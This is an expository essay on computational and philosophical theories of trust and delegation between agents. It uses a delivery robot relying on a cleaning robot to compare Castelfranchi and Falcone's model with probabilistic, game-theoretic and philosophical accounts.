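Read literally, the limit seems too strict, because every option carries some chance of unacceptable damage. X could also lose the sample in the courtyard by tipping over at the kerb, or in the loading bay if the power failed. X would have to disregard very small chances or pick the safest option, and both require it to consider probability again. The limit still has some merit, because X's estimates can be badly wrong. A robot that mistakenly puts its degree of trust at 0.99 will accept almost any stake,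 and a cap on the damage at least limits the harm this mistake can do.

### Over-confidence and under-confidence

X may hold a belief strongly without good grounds for it. Castelfranchi and Falcone call the unfounded part of trust "faith" and count it towards the degree of trust, along with the part based on reasons. X's 0.7 for persistence might come from two hundred nights in the log or from a programmer's guess. The formula gives the same result either way, although the two cases call for different behaviour. Another month of records could easily change X's choice of route if the figure is a guess, but probably wouldn't if it comes from two hundred nights. Under Castelfranchi and Falcone's rule, X has enough evidence about Y when gathering more would take more time or other resources than its contribution to the decision would justify.

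X can be over-confident in two ways. It may overrate Y, for instance by putting persistence at 0.95 when Y keeps its intention on only seven nights out of ten. X then computes 0.73 and takes a corridor it should have avoided. Or X may correctly compute 0.54 and take the corridor anyway because it accepts too much risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone call the trust dangerous and irrational in both cases. They don't call a trustor over-confident for having more well-founded trust than the decision requires. Such a trustor has been too prudent and has gathered too much evidence.

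An over-confident trustor checks too little, repairs problems late, and may leave choices to a trustee that can't make them well. An under-confident trustor passes over good partners, checks so often that it gets in the way, and gives such detailed instructions that the trustee can't use its own skill or local knowledge.

Under-confidence may be harder to correct than over-confidence. An over-confident X soon discovers its mistake when it reaches a closed door, but an X that always takes the courtyard never sees whether the doors were open. Unless it has another source of information, such as the log, it can go on underrating Y indefinitely.

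### The independence assumption

Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that the strengths of the beliefs are independent. Without some such assumption, multiplying the strengths can give the wrong probability that everything goes right. Self-doubt is an obvious case where this can happen.

Suppose that Y's motor is weak on one night in ten, which is why X puts Y's ability at 0.9. On those nights the motor strains on an earlier door, and Y concludes that it can't manage the heavy one and gives up. These nights are therefore all among the three in ten on which Y doesn't persist, so the chance that Y is able and persists is 0.7. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 because it counts the bad nights twice. The correct degree is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.60. With a threshold of 0.55, X should have taken the corridor.

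The formula can also make X slightly too trusting. On quiet nights nobody calls Y away, so it persists, but the guard also has time to walk round shutting doors. If Y persists on every night with bad circumstances, the chance that Y persists and circumstances are good is 0.6, not the 0.63 the formula gives.

X can avoid the problem by estimating each factor on the condition that the others have gone well. Y persists on 0.7 / 0.9, or about 78%, of the nights on which it is able, and multiplying by this figure gives the right answer. Persistence has to be read somewhat like this anyway, since Y can't persist in an intention it never had. But X now needs to be able to match the maintenance file on Y's motor with the count of abandoned rounds, night by night.

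Another kind of dependence arises when Y knows that X is relying on it. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that being trusted can make a trustee more willing and even more able, through pride, commitment or extra effort. The strength of X's beliefs about Y then depends partly on the decision they are supposed to inform, so X should use the values it would expect if it did delegate. In weak delegation, this complication disappears when Y doesn't know that X exists.

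I would not add a fifth factor for self-confidence to the formula, though omitting it leaves a gap. The factor would usually count the same thing twice, since Y's self-doubt may already be one reason X puts persistence at 0.7. It would also penalise a robot that doubts itself but always tries and nearly always succeeds.

If X learns that Y's map wrongly marks the door as too heavy, it should lower its value for Y's intention from 0.95 to almost zero. But it should leave the value unchanged if it learns that Y doubts it can open the door but tries every door regardless. The formula has no rule for either case, so X has to know separately how Y responds to tasks it doubts it can do.

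### Other ways to combine the beliefs

*Transitivity in Trust* replaces the product with something more general:

DoT(X, Y, τ) = f(DoC(X, Opp(Y, τ)), DoC(X, Abil(Y, τ)), DoC(X, Will(Y, τ)))

The function f only has to be monotonic, meaning that a stronger belief never lowers the degree of trust if the others stay the same. Falcone and Castelfranchi no longer treat persistence as a separate factor here, but count it, along with availability, as part of willingness. They also ignore any interference among the components.

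This version no longer assumes independence, but it rules out very little. Suppose that X's belief in Y's willingness has a strength of 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665. If f takes the smallest of the three values, the degree is 0.665 and X takes the corridor at a threshold of 0.55. If f takes the average, the degree is 0.82. The average is also monotone, but X would then rely on a robot without an arm, because 0.9 for opportunity, 0 for ability and 0.95 for willingness average 0.62, which is above the threshold.

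The minimum is easier to defend. It is correct when failures coincide as much as they can, as they did when Y gave up on exactly the nights its motor was weak. The choice between the product and the minimum therefore depends on how X thinks the failures are related.

### Logics without degrees

Herzig and colleagues keep the beliefs and drop the numbers. In their logic X either believes something or doesn't. Spelled out in full, their definition of occurrent trust, the trust that Y will act here and now, is:

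OccTrust(X, Y, α, φ) = Pref(X, Fφ) ∧ Bel(X, ¬After(Y:α, ⊥)) ∧ Bel(X, After(Y:α, φ)) ∧ Bel(X, Pref(Y, Does(Y:α, ⊤)))

After(Y:α, φ) means that φ holds after every possible execution of α by Y. The symbol ⊥ is a contradiction, which never holds, so After(Y:α, ⊥) means that Y can't execute α. Does(Y:α, ⊤) means that Y is about to do α. The four parts are still X's goal and its beliefs about Y's capability, power and intention.

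Persistence is absent because Y acts at once. Self-confidence is present only in the weak form that comes with any intention in Cohen and Levesque's sense. X can infer that Y doesn't think itself unable, but not that Y thinks itself able.

For dispositional trust, which covers longer stretches of time, the definition is:

DispTrust(X, Y, α, φ) = ¬Bel(X, G¬Pref(X, Fφ)) ∧ Bel(X, G(κ₁ → ¬After(Y:α, ⊥))) ∧ Bel(X, G(κ₂ → After(Y:α, φ))) ∧ Bel(X, G(κ₃ → Pref(Y, Does(Y:α, ⊤))))

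X doesn't rule out wanting φ one day. It believes that from now on Y can do α whenever κ₁ holds, that α produces φ whenever κ₂ holds, and that Y intends α whenever κ₃ holds. Herzig and colleagues give two examples of κ₃. A trustee may be willing to do α whenever it believes that X wants this, or it may be obedient and do α whenever it believes it is obliged to.

There is no symbol for persistence here either, but κ₃ raises the same problem. Suppose κ₃ is only that Y is at the door and the floor behind it is dirty. If Y reaches the door but a report of spilt coffee then sends it to the lobby, X's belief was false. X could add that nobody has reported a spill, that the battery is full enough, and so on, to rule out everything that might make Y drop the intention. Such a list is more informative than 0.7 because it identifies the causes, but X could rarely complete it.

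Dropping the numbers creates another difficulty. Suppose X believes whatever it thinks is at least 70% likely, and so believes that circumstances are favourable, that Y is able to open the door, that Y intends to open it and that Y will persist. This logic lets X combine its beliefs, so X also believes that all four are true, even though the product formula makes that only 54% likely, which is below the 70% threshold.

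Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini (2009), in *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, allow for more gradation. Their logic distinguishes plausible belief from certain belief and orders statements by how possible they are. They also define comparative trust, and discuss distrust, mistrust and lack of trust as separate concepts. This ordering is useful when a trustor can tell which of two things is more likely but has no basis for a figure like 0.7. But the trustor can't multiply ranks, so the ordering alone doesn't show when four conditions that are each fairly likely are doubtful in combination. The paper formalises the trustee's opportunity, skills, abilities and willingness, but not its persistence or self-confidence.

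### A probabilistic logic

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* combines logic with numbers. It treats agents as players in a game in which chance affects the outcome and players can change their goals and intentions. At each point Y has a set of legal intentions, which it is allowed to adopt, and a set of possible intentions, which it might really adopt. In the simpler case where an agent's state of mind fixes its actions, X trusts Y's competence for a task ψ to degree q or more if:

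E_X [ max over legal intentions i of Pr(ψ | Y adopts i) ] ≥ q

X trusts Y's disposition to degree q or more if:

E_X [ min over possible intentions i of Pr(ψ | Y adopts i) ] ≥ q

E_X averages over the histories that X can't tell apart, weighting each by how strongly X believes in it. Competence trust is therefore X's estimate of how likely success is if Y adopts the best intention open to it, while disposition trust is the same estimate for the worst intention Y might actually adopt.

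If Y intends to open the door and keeps that intention, the chance that X gets through is 0.9 × 0.9, so competence trust is 0.81. Now suppose Y is still choosing what to do, with a 95% chance of picking the corridor and a 5% chance of picking the lobby. Disposition trust is then zero, or close to it, because the minimum ignores how unlikely the lobby is. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* advises modellers to give agents few possible intentions. It also describes an alternative that weights Y's intentions by how likely X thinks they are, which gives 0.95 × 0.81, or about 0.77. The alternative seems closer to trust as Castelfranchi and Falcone understand it, since it uses X's expectations, while the main definition uses the intentions Y might in fact adopt, which X usually can't observe.

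Either way, disposition trust here is a forecast of success and already includes ability. A willing robot with a broken gripper would score badly on it. Multiplying it by competence trust, as a reader of the 2000 formula might, would count ability twice.

The 0.77 is higher than the original 0.54 because it leaves out the factor of 0.7 for persistence. When the logic evaluates a statement about trust, it assumes that agents keep their present goals and intentions from then on, rather than representing persistence explicitly. Fixed attitudes make the computation easier. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a model satisfies a formula of this logic. If agents never change their minds, an algorithm can decide this for formulas without beliefs or trust, though *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* concedes that this condition is often unrealistic.

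Self-confidence has no operator of its own, but it can enter through rules that make an intention depend on a belief. The paper illustrates such a rule with an investment game. Alice can invest 10 dollars with Bob, who has 5. Bob turns the 15 dollars into 40, and then either shares the money equally or keeps it all. If Bob is interested in long-term profit, he shares only when he is more than 70% sure that Alice is an active investor. Active investors invest with a probability of 0.9 and passive ones with a probability of 0.3. Bob starts out two-thirds sure that Alice is active. After she invests, his belief rises to:

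(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7

This is about 86%, so he shares. A modeller could give the cleaning robot a similar rule, under which Y adopts the intention to open a heavy door only if it is at least 90% sure that its motor is strong enough. Y's opinion of itself would then affect X's disposition trust by changing which intentions Y might adopt, and the modeller would not need to add an extra factor.

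*Support + Belief = Decision Trust* (2024) does without intentions as a separate ingredient. It builds trust in ψ on the basis of φ, written T_φ(ψ), from two beliefs:

B(φ) ∧ B(φ ⇝ ψ)

X believes φ, and believes that φ supports ψ. For the delivery robot, φ could be that Y intends to open the door at ten past two, and ψ that the door is open five minutes later. Support is weaker than logical implication, because further information can cancel it. For example, Y's intention may support the door being open, but not when combined with a coffee spill in the lobby. X can include persistence or self-confidence in φ if it has beliefs about them. If X leaves persistence out, it still relies on Y's persistence whenever it takes Y's present intention to support a result forty-five minutes away.

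## Two opposing views: trust as a probability, and trust as more than reliance

In all of these models X has beliefs about Y, and in most of them it has beliefs about what Y intends. But X may not need such beliefs to decide whether to rely on Y. If its log records that the door was open in time on 108 of the last 200 nights, X can estimate the chance at 54% and choose its route without any opinion about Y's gripper or plans. Some economists and sociologists think trust is no more than such an estimate. Many philosophers think that neither the estimate nor a set of beliefs about Y amounts to trust.

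### Trust as a subjective probability

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave a well-known definition of trust as a probability in 1988. When we call someone trustworthy, we mean that the probability of their doing something that benefits us, or at least doesn't harm us, is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them. For James Coleman, another sociologist, deciding to trust is like placing a bet. It makes sense if the chance of winning times the gain exceeds the chance of losing times the loss. Castelfranchi and Falcone use roughly the same test to decide whether a degree of trust is high enough.

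Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought* describes how economists treat trust. In this account, agents form subjective probabilities about what others will do, and try to spend as little as possible on information. They can assign a probability to any future event, and that probability reflects every belief relevant to the decision. X may well have beliefs about Y's motives, but once X has used them to arrive at a probability of, say, 54%, X has no further use for them.

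Simple counting also avoids the double counting that can distort Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula, because the log records each closed door once, whatever the reason.

Some who see trust as a bet count only certain bets as trust. The psychologist Morton Deutsch proposed in 1958 that people trust only when they stand to lose more than they would gain. By this definition, if a delivery is worth 10 to X, relying on someone to make it counts as trust if a closed door would do 12 in damage, but not if it would do 8. Coleman objected that this leaves out many ordinary cases. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree, and see no reason to require that the possible loss exceed the gain. They keep Deutsch's idea that a trustor exposes itself to danger and needs more trust when the danger is greater.

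They also reject a definition from Michael Bacharach and Gambetta, on which trusting someone gives that person a selfish reason to let the trustor down. This is true in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. But being trusted can also give someone a chance to show what they can do, and partners with a common goal trust each other even though neither would gain by failing, just as Y gains nothing by leaving X outside.

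The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993) that if trust is a probability, economics already has the concepts it needs and the word "trust" adds nothing. Coleman gives the example of a banker who lends money to a ship-owner. Williamson answered that the banker had weighed the likely gain against the risk, which left nothing for trust to explain. He called calculative trust a contradiction in terms and reserved the word "trust" for special relations between family, friends and lovers. He also thought that talk of trust in business does some harm, because only naive people take it at face value.

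Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, accepts this for trust as calculated risk, but also defends a different, non-calculative kind of trust, which calculation may precede.

### Records and checking

An agent can add other agents' experiences to its own log, as a reputation score does. Neither the log nor the score requires a theory of anybody's mind, and Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, gives a principled reason for doing without one. Burgess uses promise theory, in which an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour and cannot see inside any other agent.

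Trust on this view has two parts. One is an assessment of how likely the other agent is to keep its promise, based on its past conduct and perhaps on hearsay. A very simple agent may have to start with a fifty-fifty guess. The other part is how often to check. With X for the agent that receives the promise and Y for the one that makes it, Burgess's formula for the rate of checking is:

v = √(2(V_X − V_Y − risk) / ρ)

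V_Y is X's assessment of what Y will deliver, and V_X is X's assessment of its own effort in accepting it. "Risk" is the shortfall X will tolerate without checking, and ρ stands for how involved X is. If ρ is 2, V_X is 0.9 and the accepted risk is zero, X checks at a rate of 0.6 when V_Y is 0.54 and 0.3 when V_Y is 0.81. If V_Y is higher than V_X, X needn't check. Burgess gets the square root from an analogy with kinetic energy and an argument about units, so it is less secure than the general idea that an agent saves work by trusting.

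Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, tested a version of that idea in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players meet for 50 rounds on average. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner loses 1. Checking what the partner did reduces a player's payoff by 0.25. A tit-for-tat player copies its partner's last move, so it checks every round. A "trust-based cooperator" starts in the same way, but once its partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the player cooperates every round and checks only one round in four. If it catches its partner defecting, it goes back to tit-for-tat.

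Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.75 each per round, while two trust-based cooperators earn about 0.94 each once they trust each other, because they make fewer checks and each check lowers a player's payoff. Han and colleagues put both strategies into a population of 100, where players tend to imitate whoever does better. They added players who always cooperate, players who always defect, and "trust-based defectors", who cooperate until they have gained their partner's trust and then defect. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when each check lowered the payoff by up to about 0.3. Introducing the two trust-based strategies also raised overall cooperation under most of the conditions tested.

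A trust-based cooperator has no picture of what its partner wants or intends. It only counts moves, and in this game that works well.

Trust-based cooperation works less well against trust-based defectors. If a cooperator checks one round in four, a defector can exploit it for about four rounds before being caught. If it checks one round in twenty, the defector can exploit it for about eighteen rounds in a fifty-round game. In games averaging 20 rounds, with payoffs a thousand times larger, trust-based cooperators almost disappeared and trust-based defectors took over. In longer games, cooperators remained the most common type even at high stakes. When checking reduced payoffs only slightly, players who trusted too readily made cooperation rarer than it would have been without any trust-based strategies.

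After three rounds, a trust-based cooperator and a trust-based defector have identical records, so any score based on past conduct has to rate them equally. They differ in how long they will go on cooperating, which is what the persistence belief is about. But a player could form a correct belief about this only with evidence besides its partner's moves, and the game provides none. Occasional checking is therefore probably the best a trustor can do.

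### What a single number leaves out

Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that Williamson would be right if trust were only subjective probability. But they object that the number alone isn't enough to explain where it came from or how anyone could change it.

Williamson also took from the sociologists the example of a girl at risk of assault from a young man who is accompanying her. Castelfranchi and Falcone give her an anxious father, Mr Brown, whose son went to school with the young man. Mr Brown will ask his son about the young man's education, character and morals. He won't ask for the probability of an assault, or whether the young man draws well or what colour his car is. Coleman also stressed that trustors look for information, but Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that his theory can't predict which information trustors will look for.

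They make a similar point about attempts to raise the probability. An economist can treat honour, friendship or a contract as an incentive that changes what the other person prefers to do. Training is harder to treat this way, because it changes what people can do and how confident they are of doing it. Likewise, the two cleaning robots that X trusted equally, at 0.54, needed different fixes because one kept getting called away and the other had a worn gripper.

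A Bayesian can answer this by keeping separate probabilities for whether the gripper will hold and whether Y will be called away, and working out how a new gripper would change the overall probability. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves calculate the degree of trust by multiplying such numbers. Their argument therefore counts against using a single number, but not against using probabilities.

The Bayesian still has to choose which separate probabilities to keep. For a trustee that acts on intentions, these will roughly concern its ability, intention and persistence, and the circumstances, which are most of the items on Castelfranchi and Falcone's list. Williamson could accept the list as psychology and still avoid the word "trust" in economics, which would leave only a disagreement about vocabulary.

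*You can have your trust and calculativeness, too* gives another reply to Williamson, based on the difference between risk and uncertainty. In an uncertain environment, someone can calculate before trusting and still be open to betrayal. X is in this position on the night a new cleaning robot starts work, when the log has no entries about it.

### Judging strangers by visible signs

X might still learn something about the newcomer, such as how strong its arm is, from the model number on its casing. Falcone, Piunti and colleagues tested this kind of inference in a simulation in *From Manifesta to Krypta*. They used Bacharach and Gambetta's terms *krypta*, for the hidden qualities that determine how an agent performs, and *manifesta*, for the visible signs of those qualities.

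The simulated trustors had to choose one of 100 trustees to carry out a medical task. Each trustee belonged to one medical specialism, at a higher or lower grade, and to one of six temperaments, such as careful, impulsive or reluctant. Each category set a range for certain qualities. A lower-grade dentist, for example, had between 40 and 60 points for manual skill, and a higher-grade one between 80 and 100. A dental operation required 80 points for manual skill, 99 for dentistry and 90 each for caution, attention and availability. Trustors could see a trustee's categories but not its exact points. At least 30 trustees always had the right specialism.

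Each run lasted 200 rounds, and Falcone and colleagues averaged 30 runs for each setting. A trustor scored 1 in a round if it picked the trustee who would do the task best. In some runs, outside circumstances could also improve or worsen a trustee's performance by up to 20%. The six strategies had these average scores for the dental operation:

| What the trustor uses | No outside influence | Influence of up to 20% |
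|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Its own past results | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Visible signs | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Visible signs and circumstances | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Visible signs and past results | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The trustor that used only its own past results had to try every trustee at least once, so it spent the first 100 rounds choosing more or less at random. Its score of 0.76 is the average of 100 rounds at 0.52 and 100 at 1. The trustor that also used visible signs looked only at dentists and found the best one after about 25 rounds. After the first 100 rounds, the two did equally well.

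So the signs saved time without leading to a better final choice. Over a thousand rounds, the trustor with only past results would average about 0.95. It would overtake the trustor with only visible signs after about 335 rounds, because a trustor can use signs to pick out the good dentists but not the best of them.

Signs helped less when the task didn't point to one specialism. For an infection that any doctor might treat, the trustor that used signs and past results needed about 75 rounds to learn and scored 0.92, while the one that used only past results scored 0.84. Using more information could also lower the score. When circumstances changed performance by at most 5%, the trustor that used all three sources scored 0.93 on the dental operation, while the one that ignored circumstances scored 0.97. Falcone and colleagues suggest that the trustor using all three sources gave circumstances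 too much weight.

Falcone and colleagues assumed that signs are never deceptive and that each sign points to exactly one category. But a trust-based defector would presumably display whichever sign gained it the most trust. They also chose the ranges themselves, without medical data.

The trustor with only past results was also a rather weak comparison. Ten such trustors could try all 100 trustees in ten rounds if they shared their results. A trustor could also keep an average for each visible category and soon find that dentists do better with teeth, without knowing what qualities the signs indicate. The simulation is therefore good evidence for generalising from signs, but weaker evidence for having a theory of the trustee's mind. It doesn't test the beliefs about persistence or self-confidence, because the simulated doctors have no intentions that might lapse and no opinion of their own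 abilities.

### When trust passes from one agent to another

Instead of reading signs, X could ask an agent that already knows the trustee. Falcone and Castelfranchi set out what X has to believe before it can take over Y's trust in a third agent, Z. In slightly simplified form, X can do so for a task τ if:

- DoT(X, Y, τ) > σ
- Bel(X, DoT(Y, Z, τ) > σ)
- X believes that if Y is trustworthy for τ, Y is also trustworthy for eval(τ), the task of judging how well others do τ.

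Here DoT is the degree of trust and σ is the threshold it must exceed. The second condition concerns only what X believes about Y's trust, so X can meet all three conditions and still be misled if Y praises Z without trusting it.

The third condition is easy to overlook when both tasks are the same, since people who are good at something can often recognise others who are. It matters more when the tasks differ. Someone may trust Y as a doctor and know that Y trusts Z as a mechanic, but Y's trust is no reason to take the car to Z if garages regularly cheat Y. Falcone and Castelfranchi criticise Audun Jøsang's work on chains of trust for missing this. They read it as considering only whether the person recommending Z is sincere, though a sincere person can still be a poor judge of mechanics.

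Even a good judge's opinion may not carry over if Z, like Peter in the earlier example, would work hard for Y but not for X. The three conditions don't cover this, but for subtasks Falcone and Castelfranchi add the condition that X believes Z to be as trustworthy towards X as towards Y. In their example, Mary organises a scientific meeting for John and leaves registration to Peter and sponsorship to Alice. John can't assume that Peter and Alice would do as well if he hired them directly, because Mary may have been filling in whenever one of them fell short.

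Trusting someone can also make them more trustworthy. *The complex relationship between trusting and being trustworthy*, by Falcone and Miceli, identifies three mental paths by which this can happen. If Peter works harder because Mary in particular relies on him, her high opinion of him is correct for her own dealings with him but may be wrong for John's. Reputation scores combine many such opinions, so they are most useful where a trustee treats everyone alike, as a shop usually does.

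### Betrayal and disappointment

Both sides have assumed that X trusts Y with the door, but many moral philosophers would say that X only relies on Y. The philosopher Annette Baier wrote in 1986 that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Someone whose alarm clock fails may be disappointed but hasn't been betrayed. *The Problem of Trust* (Faulkner, 2017) gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who relied on his daily walk without trusting him to take it. He wouldn't have wronged them if he had skipped it one day.

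*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later writers have mostly kept the idea of betrayal and dropped "or at least let down". This makes the test stricter than Baier's, since one can feel let down, but not betrayed, by a friend who forgets to post a letter.

Richard Holton developed the distinction in 1994. According to McLeod's (2021) entry on trust in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Holton thinks that relying on something only requires planning on it, even with some doubt that it will happen. This is close to what X does in weak delegation, when it builds Y's action into its own plan. Holton thinks trust also requires treating the other as a person responsible for their actions, and being ready to feel betrayed. The delivery robot isn't ready to feel betrayed, and it would have no grounds to, since the cleaning robot doesn't know it exists.

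This objection puts Castelfranchi and Falcone on the same side as Gambetta. McLeod describes "risk-assessment" views, on which it matters whether the trustee will be motivated to act, but not why. Castelfranchi and Falcone consider Y's motives, but in weak delegation they use them only to predict what Y will do, and any sufficiently stable motive is enough.

McLeod gives an example in which the motive matters. An employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. The women may be right to believe that he is able and willing to treat them well and that he will continue. But they wouldn't call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Castelfranchi and Falcone could reply that the women also have the goal of not being objectified, and that they can't trust him with that. This seems a fair reply, but it shows that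 a list of beliefs about one task can leave out much of what people want to know about each other.

Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance, and their proposals have different implications for the delivery robot. Baier holds that the trustor relies on the other's goodwill. The trustee need not know about the reliance, but the cleaning robot has no goodwill towards X, so this isn't trust. On "trust-responsive" theories, which Karen Jones, Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit have defended, the trustor expects the other to treat being relied on as a reason to act. The trustee therefore has to know about the reliance, so weak delegation can never count as trust.

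Katherine Hawley's theory counts more cases as trust. On her view, trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The commitment can be to somebody else, as when a parent relies on a friend's promise to bring their daughter home from a party. If the cleaning schedule counts as a commitment to the building's manager, X may trust the cleaning robot after all. But Andrew Kirton describes a navy veteran who trusted his rescuers to ignore a commitment. They had a duty to save the officers first, although the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while he and the other enlisted men were struggling in the water. He felt betrayed when the rescuers followed that duty.

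### "Genuine" social trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone treat Baier's kind of trust as a special case. They use the word so broadly that, according to their 2020 handbook chapter, people can trust instruments and technologies. Within this broad category, *Trust Theory* connects "genuine" social trust with adoption, where X expects Y to take on X's goal because it is X's goal. This is the stronger form of trust described in Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Social Trust* (2001). Y may adopt the goal out of affection or self-interest, or because of a social norm.

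On this account, X would genuinely trust Y if it expected Y to open the door for the sake of the parcel. As things are, X trusts Y only in the broad sense. One advantage of the broad category is that it covers both kinds of trust, which the same faults can spoil. If Y's gripper is worn or Y abandons its intention, the door will stay shut whether Y was acting for X or only cleaning the floor.

Jones uses "trust" more narrowly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Jones wrote in 1996 that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". This rules out trusting a door handle, but perhaps not a cleaning robot that acts on intentions.

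One of Holton's examples causes more trouble for genuine trust. A confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill to get money out of them. He expects the victim to adopt his goal, or at least the goal he pretends to have, so he seems to meet the condition for genuine social trust. Yet Holton says the trickster doesn't trust the victim, and most people would probably agree. Zac Cogley explains this by arguing that a trustor has to believe the other person *owes* them goodwill, which the trickster doesn't believe.

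If Cogley is right, adoption isn't what makes trust more than reliance. Castelfranchi and Falcone's strict delegation, in which Y knows that X is relying on it and has accepted the task, comes closer. X can reasonably complain if Y breaks their agreement. Strict delegation may therefore explain betrayal better than genuine trust does, although it can't explain betrayal between friends who have never agreed on anything.

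Some trust fits none of these views well. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car despite believing the teenager may well abuse their trust, because they hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible in time. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. On Gambetta's view, parents who trust would think good behaviour more likely than these parents do, and Castelfranchi and Falcone's disposition belief is weak or missing. The case is awkward for Baier too, since parents who half expected the teenager to misuse the car are unlikely to feel betrayed if it happens. *Trust Theory* distinguishes trust as an attitude from trust as an act, so Castelfranchi and Falcone could say that the parents perform the act with little of the attitude. Lending the car may still be a good decision if the parents mainly want the teenager to become a responsible adult.

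Whether to call weak delegation "trust" is largely a question of words, but whether the possibility of betrayal should affect anyone's decisions is a more substantial question. Castelfranchi and Falcone already allow that a failure can do extra damage, such as shame or a bad reputation, and they could treat betrayal the same way. If betrayal added 3 to X's loss of 8 from a closed door, and X had no other route, the degree of trust X needed would rise from 0.44 to 0.52. Some of Baier's critics hold that the risk of betrayal adds nothing to the risk of disappointment. Hinchman (2017), in *On the Risks of Resting Assured*, disagrees, despite sharing their view that Baier makes trust too much a matter of morality. A larger loss could represent how betrayal affects a decision, but it wouldn't explain why a closed door is worse when somebody had promised to open it.

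McLeod finds little agreement about what separates trust from reliance, and some philosophers have concluded that there are several kinds of trust. Baratella, Amaral and colleagues deny both that there is a single trust relation and that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. Castelfranchi and Falcone could accept much of this, since they too deny that trust is a single mental state. According to McLeod, most philosophers are still looking for one feature that distinguishes all trust from mere reliance.

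## Trust in cooperation and teamwork

So far the cleaning robot, Y, has not known about the parcel. Suppose the staff fit both robots with radios. At 1:30 the delivery robot, X, asks Y to have the corridor door open by 2:15, and Y agrees. This is strict delegation. Y adopts X's goal of having the door open and keeps it only as long as X does.

### What both robots believe after an agreement

Before X asks Y to open the door, X needs fewer beliefs than in weak delegation. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, X must want the door open, believe that Y has the power to open it, and prefer to have Y open it. X need not yet believe that Y will open it, since the request is meant to get Y to do so. Y must believe that it has the power to open the door.

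Once Y accepts, the two robots have a set of mutual beliefs. A belief is mutual if both hold it, both believe that the other holds it, and so on without end. X and Y mutually believe that:

1. X wants the door open in time.
2. X believes that Y has the power to open it.
3. X prefers to have Y open it.
4. Y believes that it has this power.
5. X believes that Y will open it in time.
6. X has the goal of getting it open through Y.
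7. X has the goal of not opening it itself.
8. Y has a commitment to X to open it for X.
9. Y believes that X wants it open.
10. Y intends to open it for X.

Much of this was already true of X in weak delegation, but now Y knows it too. The fourth belief is Y's self-confidence. In weak delegation, X had to guess whether Y thought it could open the door. Now, if Y's map wrongly marks the door as too heavy, Y will refuse the request, and X will find out at half past one rather than when it finds the door closed. X can then tell Y about its new motor and ask again.

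A mutual belief, unlike common knowledge, can be false. Both robots can be confident that Y can open the door even if somebody has fitted a round knob that Y's gripper can't turn. Y might also accept the task while privately thinking that it can't do it. By the definition there would then be no agreement, because Y lacks one of the required beliefs, but X would have no way of noticing.

A robot that gives itself a 40% chance of success can't honestly make this agreement, since having the power to do something means being likely to succeed. At most it can agree to try. So strict delegation excludes a trustee that doubts itself but nearly always succeeds, although X could rely on it in weak delegation.

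Longin and Nguyen object that Falcone and Castelfranchi leave the communication in delegation implicit. In their own theory, delegation can be a request, which Y may refuse, or an order, which Y may not refuse, as when a company president sends an employee to a press meeting. The objection is fair, since the ten beliefs don't describe the message that produced them. But Longin and Nguyen's definitions don't require Y to accept, so a request that Y ignored could still count as delegation, even though Y's answer matters more to X's trust than the request does.

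### How commitment supports persistence

None of the ten beliefs mentions persistence. X has to infer it from Y's commitment and intention.

The agreement gives Y a second reason to open the door, which remains even if somebody has already mopped the floor behind it. X knows this reason because it is X's own need. When someone reports a coffee spill in the lobby, Y should weigh its promise to X as well as the state of the two floors. But if the ranking rule in Y's software gives no weight to promises, the agreement won't keep Y in the corridor.

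X takes on a commitment as well. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that when X delegates a task to Y, Y is entitled to pursue it, which means that both know X is committed not to oppose Y or act surprised. X would break this commitment by asking Y to open the door and then asking the guard to lock it.

Commitment helps less if Y drops its intention because of a false belief or a random choice. Adoption also creates a new risk, because Y keeps the goal only while it thinks X has it. If Y sees X rolling towards the courtyard, it may wrongly conclude that X no longer needs the door and drop the goal. Y couldn't make this mistake in weak delegation, because its plans had nothing to do with X.

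### Open and closed delegation

Delegation is closed when X tells Y to turn the handle of the east door at ten past two, and open when X asks only for a way through by a quarter past two. X can also leave open whether Y acts at all, by telling Y to open the door "if necessary" and letting Y decide when it is.

With open delegation, Y can choose another door if a trolley blocks the east one, but X has to trust Y with more. Falcone and Castelfranchi's list includes finding a plan, choosing between plans, intending the chosen plan and persisting in it, securing the necessary resources, and checking its own performance. X may trust Y with only some of these. If X trusts Y to open a door but not to choose one, X can choose the door itself and delegate only the opening.

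What counts as persistence also depends on the type of delegation. In closed delegation, Y persists by carrying out the action X specified, whereas in open delegation Y should persist in getting X through but give up a plan that isn't working. A robot that keeps pushing at the blocked east door doesn't help X by persisting.

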